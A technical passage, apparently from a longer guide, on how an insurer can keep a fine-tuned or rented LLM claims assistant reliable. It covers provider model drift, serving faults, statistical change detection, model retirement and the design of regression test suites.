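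With a small adapter, the insurer would do better to discard the old one at each update and train a new one from the untouched base model on all the examples it still wants to use. It can then leave out letters that no longer reflect its rules, whose effects might not fully disappear if it kept training the old adapter. Training on a few thousand letters is quick, so reusing the old adapter would save little time. The new adapter still needs a full set of tests, since even a different random seed can change how often the model refuses.

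Restarting from the base model makes less sense after an expensive stage such as Thomson Reuters' continued pretraining. A company can instead save the model after that stage and start each later round of fine-tuning from the saved copy. It should still go back to a base model if the saved copy fails a test that the original base model passed, or if a better base model appears.

### With only a hosted service

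A company that fine-tunes through a provider's service usually can't calculate gradients, restrict the weights or patch the result. Seth and colleagues recommend steering and filters when the weights are locked. But steering alters a model's internal activity while it generates text, and customers can't access that activity through an ordinary API. The company therefore controls only the data, the software around the model, and perhaps a few training settings.

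The insurer can still approximate the KL penalty through the data. It would send the base model a varied set of general and risky prompts, sample replies at the normal level of randomness, remove any bad ones, and add the rest to the training set. If it kept every reply, the supervised loss on them would on average equal the KL divergence plus a constant that training can't change. The share of these replies in the training set would control the strength of the penalty, as β does. Fraser and colleagues' experiment with a model's own answers supports this approach.

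If the service lets customers choose how many times to train on the data, the insurer should train a few versions and test each one, because the version with the lowest task loss isn't necessarily the safest. If refusals have weakened, the insurer can try a short extra round of training on refusals and ordinary questions that sound similar. Ten refusals were enough in Guo and colleagues' experiment, and *Safety at One Shot* describes a repair that uses a single example.

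The insurer can also leave some decisions to the original base model. That model could read each message first and pick out requests for legal advice, which the software would answer with a fixed reply. The fine-tuned model would then handle only ordinary claims questions. This requires an extra model call for every message, and the base model will misjudge some messages, but fine-tuning can't weaken this check because it doesn't change the base model.

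## Why does a deployed model change when its owner has not retrained it?

If the insurer rents the base model that identifies requests for legal advice, the provider can change that model and may not announce it.

### Snapshots and aliases

Each request to a rented model names either a dated snapshot or an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. OpenAI, for example, lists the snapshot gpt-4-0613, from June 2023, beside the alias gpt-4. A company that uses an alias gets improvements automatically, but it also gets changes it hasn't tested.

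A dated snapshot should keep the same weights, but its replies also depend on how the provider runs the model, which can change while the name stays the same.

| What the provider can change | Possible effect on the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Weights | Any behaviour can change. Using a snapshot should prevent this. |
| Hidden instructions, added to the company's own prompt | Replies become chattier and break the fixed format. |
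| Filters on requests or replies | Questions about fires or injuries start to meet refusals. |
| Numerical precision, the number of bits used for each weight or calculation (fewer bits cost less) | Word probabilities shift slightly, which tips some borderline decisions. |
| Serving software, which routes requests and picks each token | A fault spoils some replies and leaves the rest alone. |
| Default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model reasons before replying | Replies become slower and dearer, or hastier. |

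Under an alias, all six can change at once.

Hidden instructions matter most in chat products, where the provider writes the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on X, received a version with an altered system prompt. Grok's maker blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Even without such incidents, chat products can perform differently from the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbot. The insurer's staff therefore can't check the assistant by typing questions into the provider's chatbot.

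When a model's behavior changes, it is hard to tell whether a change in filters or something else caused it. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe a system that sends the same questions to several models every week. GPT-5's refusal rate on prompts about abortion rose in September 2025 and returned to its earlier level a week later. Metaxa and Engler say that such data can't prove a cause. A rise that lasts one week could also be chance.

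The effect of a setting can change too. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes experiments that used a short prompt command meant to limit a rented DeepSeek model's reasoning. By September 2026, the command was making the model reason for longer, so the researchers dropped it and doubled the output limit. On 19 September, DeepSeek redirected the model's name to a newer model without notice. Replies then carried a different model name, and the old name had disappeared from the provider's list. The name in each reply is easy to record, but Facchini's 2025 baseline did not include it.

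### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changing models and a good example of how such studies can be misread. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The prompts in one test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied, and they took the figures as confirmation.

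But all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases neither version did the arithmetic. The March version listed the possible divisors and then answered without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's usual answer had changed, and that the original study gave no evidence that the model had lost an ability.

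Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers of their own. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which called about 99% of all the numbers composite. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism still applies, because the 84.0% doesn't show that the March version could do the task. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those composites are even or end in 5. A rule that called these numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. Looking at the last digit wouldn't have helped on Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which left out every number with a factor below 30.

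GPT-4's response to the instruction to think step by step changed between March and June. In March, the instruction raised the model's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, the instruction made almost no difference to accuracy, and the answers averaged four characters because the model mostly wrote just yes or no.

A change like this can harm a business even if the model has lost no ability. Suppose the insurer's software expects an explanation followed by an answer, and the model starts to give only the answer. The software then fails, even though the model could still explain itself if someone rewrote the prompt. Similarly, in the study's programming test, the June version of GPT-4 added explanatory text around its code. A person might welcome that text, but a program that tried to run the whole reply would crash.

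Customers who used an alias received such updates automatically. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) found that 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy over an update. More than half of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task. The insurer therefore can't tell from other customers' praise or complaints how an update will affect its own assistant.

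### One name, two months apart

A newer study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger change behind an alias. It examined how models respond to people with delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A judge model, GPT-5, scored each reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

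A test of the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 used the same opening prompts as a benchmark run in mid-August. The model's replies had shown roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to produce a reversal this large. A change in the test itself is also an unlikely explanation, because a second alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, behaved about the same on both dates.

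OpenAI's documentation said that the alias gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using, so customers knew that the model could change, but not when or how. This change was an improvement, at least for vulnerable users. Kirgis and colleagues still conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" when the tested model can differ from the one deployed the next day. That conclusion is too strong for dated snapshots but reasonable for aliases. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the comparison, because the company withdrew both aliases in 2026.

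### Faults in the serving software

Answers can get worse even when nobody meant to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025.

The first was in routing. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could accept much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some customers repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing.

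The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might include a Thai word.

The third fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude calculated the probability of each token with 16-bit numbers, but the software that translates Anthropic's code for the chips converted some operations to 32 bits. Parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, after rewriting the code in a way they believed fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another fault, because the shortcut the system used to find the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results.

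Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand and that these bugs alone caused the problems. If so, the weights stayed the same throughout, and using a snapshot would not have protected the insurer. Its choice of cloud service would have mattered more, since misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic through Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's.

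Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The insurer would probably not have noticed the first fault early either. If it had rerun 500 stored questions when 0.8% of requests were being sent to the wrong servers, only about four of its questions would have been affected, and some of those answers might still have been right. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

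### How an outsider can test for a change

The insurer can't inspect the weights of a rented model, but it can compare the model's outputs on two dates. In the method from *You've Changed* (2025), testers collect a large sample of ordinary text replies on each date and use a standard statistical test to judge whether both samples came from the same model. Most such methods are expensive because they need many replies at every check.

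Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by finding prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided. A model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score, so each appears half the time, and an update then raises one token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 51 to 49 in favor of that token, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes more than 99 to 1.

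If a single token is clearly ahead, low temperature has the opposite effect, because a small update leaves the same token on top and the output doesn't change at all. The method therefore depends on finding near-ties, which the study calls border inputs. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they turn out to be common, probably because computers round the scores and because the calculations vary slightly between runs. The test has four steps:

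1. Send many random prompts of one token each, three times, at temperature zero. Keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each answer appears. This is the baseline.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times, which makes 15 requests.
4. For each prompt, calculate the distance d = ½ Σ |p_baseline − p_new|, where the sum runs over the possible answers, and average it over the five prompts. A high average indicates a change.

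If a prompt used to produce two answers equally often and now always produces one of them, d is 0.5. But an unchanged model would also give the same answer to such a prompt three times in a row in a quarter of cases. It would do so on all five prompts in about one check in 1,024, so hourly checks would produce eight or nine false alarms a year. The insurer could avoid most of them by repeating the check before it acts.

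Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on nine small open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. Given one altered and one unaltered model at random, it scored the altered one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 87% when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At that cost, the next-best method that reads only the replies had a rate of 61%, and reaching 88% with it cost $67 a year.

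The test doesn't work on every endpoint (a model as served by one provider). Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints and found them on 78%.

Their earlier test is cheaper still, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x" several times on each of two dates, asks for one token in reply, and averages the logarithm of each token's probability. The test then calculates

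S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(first date) − āᵢ(second date)|

where n is the number of tokens and āᵢ is the average for token i. To find out whether S is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles all the samples into two random groups many times and counts how often the shuffled S is at least as large. This costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks. However, when Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of those that responded returned the probabilities.

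### What the tests have found

With this earlier test, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by other companies. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The newer test, run on 53 endpoints for 23 days, found lasting changes on eight. One of these occurred because Together AI, according to its public record, redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion on 29 January 2026.

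These results suggest that even an open-weight model is stable only if customers run it themselves. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also reports that the stability of the same named model varies widely, both between hosts and within a single host.

The evidence that OpenAI alters its dated snapshots is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) concludes that OpenAI silently updated gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between May and June 2026. The experiment measured how strongly the model, acting as a judge, influenced the preferences of other agents. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Chance can't explain this difference, but a fault in the experiment's software could, for instance if it had stopped reading the judge's replies correctly. The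 one-letter test found no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025, but that was too early to show whether the model changed in 2026.

A clean result from the one-letter test is also weak evidence that the filters are unchanged. If OpenAI had briefly tightened its rules on abortion in September 2025, the model's reply to "x" would have stayed the same. To detect such a change, the insurer would need to include some of its own sensitive questions, such as those about injuries or suspected fraud, in its regular checks.

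Changes that affect only some requests take more work to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many test requests are needed to detect that a share ε of them goes to a different model. The number is proportional to 1/ε if the different model gives some answers that the intended model almost never gives, and to 1/ε² if both models give those answers at similar rates. For a share of 0.8%, as in the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, 1/ε is 125 and 1/ε² is 15,625. The number of requests needed is a multiple of these values that depends on how certain the tester wants to be.

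All these tests show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. An upgrade to the provider's chips can trigger them as easily as a new model. The insurer can best use them to decide when to rerun its stored questions, which cost more to run but show whether the assistant still meets its requirements.

### When the provider retires a model

A provider can also withdraw a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Its first GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, is due to shut down sixteen months later, on 11 December 2026. An insurer that expects to use its assistant for five years should plan to change models several times.

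When a provider shuts down a base model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. In April 2026, OpenAI set 23 October as the shutdown date for a group of older models, including customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. It recommended newer base models as replacements. Customers who had kept their training examples could fine-tune again, but they had little time to do it on the same platform because self-serve fine-tuning was due to close in January 2027.

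Testing services can close as well. OpenAI scheduled both its Evals platform, which customers used to test their systems, and its storage of customers' prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. A company that kept its baseline only on that platform could have lost it eleven days before the GPT-5 snapshot was due to be retired. The insurer should keep its questions, prompts and past answers in its own files.

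Changing the model's name in the software takes a minute, but getting the application to work again usually takes much longer. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Their answers about those swaps were as follows.

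| Result of the swap | Share of those who had swapped |
|---|---|
| Almost no extra effort | 13% |
| A few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| More than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| The new model performed as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and they reworked the application, or they went back to the old model | 45% |

Six months' notice looks sufficient for most of these swaps, while two weeks does not. But the survey didn't ask why companies changed models, and many presumably chose to, perhaps for a lower price. Some of the 45% would have had a harder time after a forced change, because a company can't go back to a model its provider has retired.

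Ren Zhang, who leads AI products at PayPal, told VentureBeat that the company had decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to fine-tune again for each new model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, said that executives often assume a newer model will give better results. He said this is often untrue because engineers have built the software around the old model's behavior.

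Even a replacement that scores better on average will do worse on some questions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) ran the same test questions several times on the old and new versions of two small open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion weights. After the updates, 21% of the answers had reliably changed in one model and 28% in the other. Some answers got better and others got worse, so most of the changes cancelled out, leaving a small overall gain. Larger models may behave differently. If 21% of the answers to the insurer's 500 stored questions changed, someone would have to read 105 replies.

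The insurer may face the same problem with its judge model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that mark essays, and found that all five updates changed how severely the model marked. Some made it harsher and others more lenient, even within one provider's range. If the insurer updated its judge and its assistant on the same day, it couldn't tell which update had changed the scores. It should update one at a time, and have the old and new judges score the same stored answers before it drops the old one.

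### What freezing a downloaded model does not prevent

An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids most of these problems. It can keep the weights, the adapter and the serving software unchanged, and no provider can retire its copy. It can check that the weights are still the same by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents.

Replies may vary even at temperature zero. Servers process several requests at once, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different total. The difference rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the reply. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* cites earlier work in which a model with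 120 billion weights gave identical outputs in only about 12.5% of runs, while models with 7 or 8 billion weights were fully consistent under the same settings. An insurer with its own servers could install software that researchers have written to remove the effect of group size.

Even if the insurer runs its own model and tries to keep everything unchanged, it will eventually have to install a security update or replace a broken chip. Either can alter the rounding or introduce a fault like Anthropic's. The insurer has to find such faults itself, whereas a provider's engineers would look for them in a rented model, so it should rerun its tests after every such change.

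Freezing the weights also doesn't help when users ask new kinds of questions, when the right answers change, or when the model has faults that nobody noticed at launch. If a much better model appears, the insurer may still decide to switch to it, which would take the same weeks of work, but it can keep the old assistant running until the new one passes its tests.

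## What should be retested, and when?

The insurer needs to check whether a change has broken something that used to work, whether it rents its model or runs its own. The usual tool is a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that engineers rerun after each change. Each case contains a customer's message, the documents and account details that go with it, and a rule for deciding whether the assistant's reply passes.

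### Building the suite

The insurer's next step is to rank its expectations by the harm a failure would do. *RADE* puts a price on a failure where that price can be defended. If a needless transfer takes £5 of a handler's time and happens in 10% of conversations, it costs an average of 50p per conversation, and the insurer can weigh that against the cost of a better model. But there is no sensible price for a family learning after a flood that they never had the cover the assistant described. For harms like this, *RADE* sets a maximum probability, and savings elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it.

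Staff then write the cases, which they can take from real conversations with the personal details removed, from complaints, and from replies that handlers had to correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases based on real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small suite. Failures that somebody fixed by editing the prompt should stay in the suite. Badagi and colleagues suggest checking these first after a model update, since a new model may respond differently to the edit.

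Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test case. The insurer should decide whether "£300, is that really all?" counts as a dispute before adding it to the suite. Staff should also write a reply that ought to pass and check that the scoring accepts it. Scoring faults can have a large effect on results. Claude Opus 4.5 at first got 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, partly because the scoring rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed several such problems and ran the model in less restrictive software, it got 95%.

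The finished suite might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Type of case | Harm if the assistant fails | Cases | How to score it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer disputes a decision or amount | A valid complaint never reaches a handler | 40 | Exact rule: the log shows a transfer | 40 |
| Question about policy terms | Customer relies on cover that doesn't exist | 200 | Compare figures and exclusions with the policy | 198, and no promise of excluded cover |
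| Request for legal advice | Customer makes a legal decision on a bad guess | 60 | Judge model, with a person reading a sample | 59 |
| Ordinary question in legal-sounding language | Customer gets no answer | 60 | Judge model, with a person reading a sample | 58 |
| Grumble or query that needs no transfer | Handler's time is wasted | 40 | Exact rule: the log shows no transfer | 30 |

The format rule applies to all 400 cases. If the claims software can't read a reply, the case fails whatever the reply says.

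The insurer should score each test case with the cheapest method that can do it reliably. A program can check a log instantly and gives the same result every time. It can also compare the figures in a reply with those in the policy, as long as someone updates the expected answers when the policy changes. Deciding whether a reply amounts to legal advice requires reading it, and a judge model can read 120 replies for far less than a solicitor would charge. Anthropic advises giving the judge one criterion at a time, letting it answer "unknown", and comparing its verdicts with experts' before relying on it. After that, people need to read only a sample of the replies and any that the judge marked "unknown".

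Testers disagree about whether to score the steps that lead to a reply. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require a particular order of tool calls, because models often find valid approaches that nobody expected. Badagi and colleagues argue that a model that takes the wrong steps may still reach the right answer by luck. The insurer can settle this by asking whether a step matters in itself. The assistant must confirm a customer's identity before it discusses a claim, so a test case should fail if the assistant discusses the claim first. But it can look up the policy and the claim in either order.

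Many test cases need the claims database, and testers usually substitute a simulated one so the tests can't alter real claims. Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) point out in *PRISM* that a simulated tool that always returns the same value tests only one path through the conversation. If the simulated database shows every claim as open, the tests won't show what the insurer's assistant says about a closed one.

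The insurer records a baseline by running the suite several times on the current version and storing every reply. It should keep the cases, scoring rules and replies in plain files that any testing tool can read. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to close in November 2026, and before that date it made customers' tests read-only and published instructions for moving them to another tool, Promptfoo.

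### Why each category needs its own pass mark

Suppose the current version passes 385 of the 400 cases, exactly meeting every mark in the table. An update then makes the assistant more reluctant to transfer customers. It stops making the ten needless transfers, but it also fails to transfer six of the 40 customers with a dispute. The total rises from 385 to 389 and the pass rate from 96.3% to 97.3%, even though 15% of the customers with a dispute no longer reach a person.

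The insurer would reject this update if it scored disputes separately. Chishti and colleagues call this kind of check a compatibility gate. A failure in any category triggers a review before the company adopts the new version. Badagi and colleagues allow a weighted average for qualities such as style but make factual correctness and safety mandatory.

A category's total can also hide failures concentrated in one group of customers. The current version's ten needless transfers meet the mark of 30, but all ten might involve customers who write in Portuguese. *RADE* therefore applies its limits on serious harm to each affected group as well as to the average. The insurer could do the same by labelling each case with the customer's language and checking the failures for each language.

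### Frozen cases and fresh ones

The insurer keeps its test cases the same because otherwise it couldn't compare this month's result with last month's. Over time, though, fixed cases become a worse guide to how the assistant treats customers. Customers start asking about other things, and engineers adjust the prompt until the failing cases pass, which may not improve answers to similar questions. Zhou warns that fixed sets of provocative prompts, in particular, become outdated as models and their use change.

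*RADE* therefore tests each update on a fresh set of cases as well. The insurer might take 100 conversations from the past month, write pass rules for them, and run both the old and new versions on them. Comparing the two versions can show whether the engineers have fitted the assistant to the frozen suite. If six months of prompt edits have raised the score on the frozen cases from 90% to 96%, but both versions score 84% on the fresh ones, the edits have helped almost entirely with questions the engineers had already seen.

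Some fresh cases will be worth keeping. The insurer can add them to the frozen suite with a date and report their results separately at first, so that the old total remains comparable.

### When to run the tests

| What has changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Weights, after fine-tuning | Everything, plus general tests of refusals and abilities, on the base model and the previous version too |
| Model version | Everything, before any customer uses it |
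| Prompt | Everything, or at least the cases that use that prompt and any later prompt that depends on it |
| Policy documents or search | Policy questions, checking first that the search finds the right passage |
| Tools or claims software | Disputes, needless transfers and the reply format |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort | Everything |
| A failure reported by a customer or handler | The affected category, with a new case based on the failure |
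| Nothing that anyone knows of | Everything, every night, and fresh cases every month |

The last row covers changes that a provider doesn't announce. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the tests at least daily and investigating when a prompt's score has fallen by more than 5% over a week. The 5% threshold looks like a rule of thumb, and a company could reasonably choose a stricter one for disputes than for tone.

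Zhou suggests saving effort by matching the tests to the size of the change, with a full run for a new provider and a small selection for a minor prompt edit. This makes sense when people have to score the replies. When programs and judge models do most of the scoring, a full run is cheap. At 4,000 input tokens per case, 400 cases use 1.6 million tokens, which cost 80 cents at $0.50 per million. The replies and the judge add to this, but even with a model ten times as expensive, the main cost is likely to be the staff time spent reading failed cases.

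Small edits can also do unexpected damage. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* gives a worked example set at an insurer whose programmers use Claude to write code. One line in their instructions to Claude forbids recording the contents of replies from the claims system, because they may contain personal information. Someone deletes the line to shorten the file, thinking that another safeguard covers it. In a test that involves adding logging, Claude then records a whole reply, including a customer's name and phone number in a free-text field. The company's privacy check passes because it covers only fields labelled as personal, but a separate check on the log's contents fails, which blocks the deletion. The example is invented, so it shows how such tests work but not how often they prevent leaks.

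### One change at a time

If the insurer changes its model and its prompt on the same day and the score falls, it won't know which to undo. Badagi and colleagues recommend testing the new model with the existing prompt first, and only then changing the prompt. The results might be:

| Model | Prompt | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 385 |
| New | Old | 389 |
| New | New | 378 |

A company that tested only the first and last combinations would probably blame the new model. The result from the middle combination suggests keeping that model and dropping the new prompt.

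Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what can happen when changes arrive close together. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
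- On 26 March, it changed the software to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which it removed four days later.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. The instruction about length had gone through several weeks of internal testing, but engineers discovered its effect only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

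Testing each change separately isn't enough, because some faults appear only when changes are combined. Anthropic says the length instruction caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. The insurer therefore has to test the exact combination it plans to release, as in the last row of the table above.

### Counting the cases that change

New failures and improvements can cancel out in the pass rate, so the insurer should also calculate the outcome-change rate, the share of cases on which two versions reach different outcomes. *RADE* calls this rate D.

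The insurer can use pass or fail as the outcome, instead of the type of reply, so that a wrong excess also counts as a change. If w cases went from pass to fail, b went from fail to pass, and n is the number of cases, then

outcome-change rate = (w + b)/n

change in pass rate = (b − w)/n

Suppose the insurer tests a new model version on its 400 cases and 22 outcomes change, 14 from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. The outcome-change rate is 22/400, or 5.5%. The number of passes falls from 385 to 379, which lowers the pass rate by 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points.

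A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures negative flips as a share of the cases the old version got right, which here is 14/385, or 3.6%. The denominator matters when comparing figures from different sources, especially if the old version failed often. The study also looked for signals that predict which cases will flip and concluded that none works universally, so the insurer can't safely save money by rerunning only the cases that look fragile.

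Someone should read all 22 changed cases. If the assistant quotes last year's excess in five of the 14 new failures, the search may be finding an old document, and the new model may not be the cause. If one of the new failures is a missed dispute, the new version fails that category's mark regardless of the other 21 cases. The counts alone don't show whether the assistant has got worse overall, because some cases also change by chance.

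### What published systems have found

There is little direct evidence on how well these methods work, and much of it comes from companies that sell models, software or advice. None of the published work described here compares similar companies with and without a regression suite to see whether the suite reduced failures for customers.

Chishti and colleagues tried their update-governance method in a study published in April 2026. They entered 25 programming prompts into seven Claude models by hand, through Anthropic's chat website. The prompts covered authentication, data validation and structured output, such as text in a fixed format for another program to read. Code for authentication and database queries was fairly stable, but structured output often changed. For example, one model wrapped its output in extra information, and another wrote in the wrong programming language. Either change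 could break software that receives the output, so the results support testing structured output separately.

The study is less convincing about unannounced updates and overall scores. Most of its comparisons are between different models, which are expected to differ, and a chat website adds instructions that programmers can't see. Its only sign of an unannounced change is the database function that passed one day and failed the next, which could easily be chance. Chishti and colleagues conclude that testing by category reveals problems that overall scores miss, but they give no pass rates, overall or by category, so readers can't check this.

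Chaitanya and Gundakaram, who work for Yellow.ai, a seller of customer-service assistants, report much larger numbers. Their system, PRISM, uses a language model to write tests from a company's requirements, then simulates whole conversations, judges them, and edits the prompt until the tests pass. After launch, it reruns the tests every day. Over 21 days, they ran it on 35 assistants with an average of 52 tests each. Of the 735 daily runs, 728 found no failures. The other seven runs found failures in four assistants, and PRISM repaired all of these failures within 24 hours.

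The reported 99% production reliability is the share of test runs without a failure. It doesn't measure how many real customers got the right service. The tests came from the same requirements as the prompts, and PRISM had already edited the prompts to pass those tests. GPT-4.1 both played the assistant and judged the results, so it could misinterpret a rule and then approve the mistake. But staff reviewed the tests beforehand, which should have removed some of these mistakes.

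It is also unclear whether the seven failures were drift. The daily runs involved about 38,000 test conversations, enough that a few could fail by chance even if nothing had changed. Chaitanya and Gundakaram don't mention rerunning the failed tests before the repair. A test that failed by chance would probably have passed the next day with the old prompt.

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) examined this kind of variation in financial work. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions from company filings, writing a summary for a client in a fixed format, and writing database queries. They ran each combination of model and task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs with identical output in two of the tasks.

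| Model | Questions on filings, temperature 0 | Questions on filings, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 56.3 | 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 56.3 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3 | 25 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

For most of the models, the amount of variation depended heavily on the task. An insurer should expect answers based on retrieved documents to vary more than short structured output, and should record a separate baseline for each.

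The evidence is too weak to support the study's main conclusion that only models with 7 or 8 billion weights suit regulated financial work. The study tested one model with 120 billion weights, and its results may have varied because of how the host ran it. Sixteen identical results out of 16 are also compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81%. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models they recommend.

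More importantly, the test measured repeatability, not correctness, as they acknowledge. A model that quoted the same wrong excess 16 times would score 100%, and one that gave the right excess in varying words would score badly. They also checked whether numbers agreed to within 5%, a tolerance borrowed from auditing. The insurer couldn't use it, because £260 would pass for an excess of £250.

Zhou offers the most complete plan of the four, with tests for six kinds of risk, including false statements, leaks of private data and faults that appear after updates. Zhou usefully suggests planting made-up names and record numbers in the test documents to see whether the assistant reveals them where it shouldn't. Zhou applied the plan to an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software, but says that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations. The plan also leaves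 each company to choose its own pass marks.

### Release, rollback and repair

A new version that passes the suite may still fail on real conversations. In shadow running, the software sends the new version copies of customers' messages while the old version keeps answering. Staff then compare the two sets of replies without risk to customers. The comparison is fair only up to the first reply that differs, because the customer's next message responds to what the old version said. The insurer also has to give the new version simulated tools, or both versions might transfer the same customer.

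The insurer can then release the new version to a small share of customers, say 5%. It should assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that nobody gets two different assistants during one claim. Zhou recommends deciding in advance what would stop the release. The insurer might stop if the assistant even once promises cover that the policy excludes, or if the share of customers who have to ask again rises by a set amount. Without such a rule, staff who have spent weeks on the new version may be tempted to explain away the first complaints. A small release can still miss rare faults, since a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand may well not appear in the first 500.

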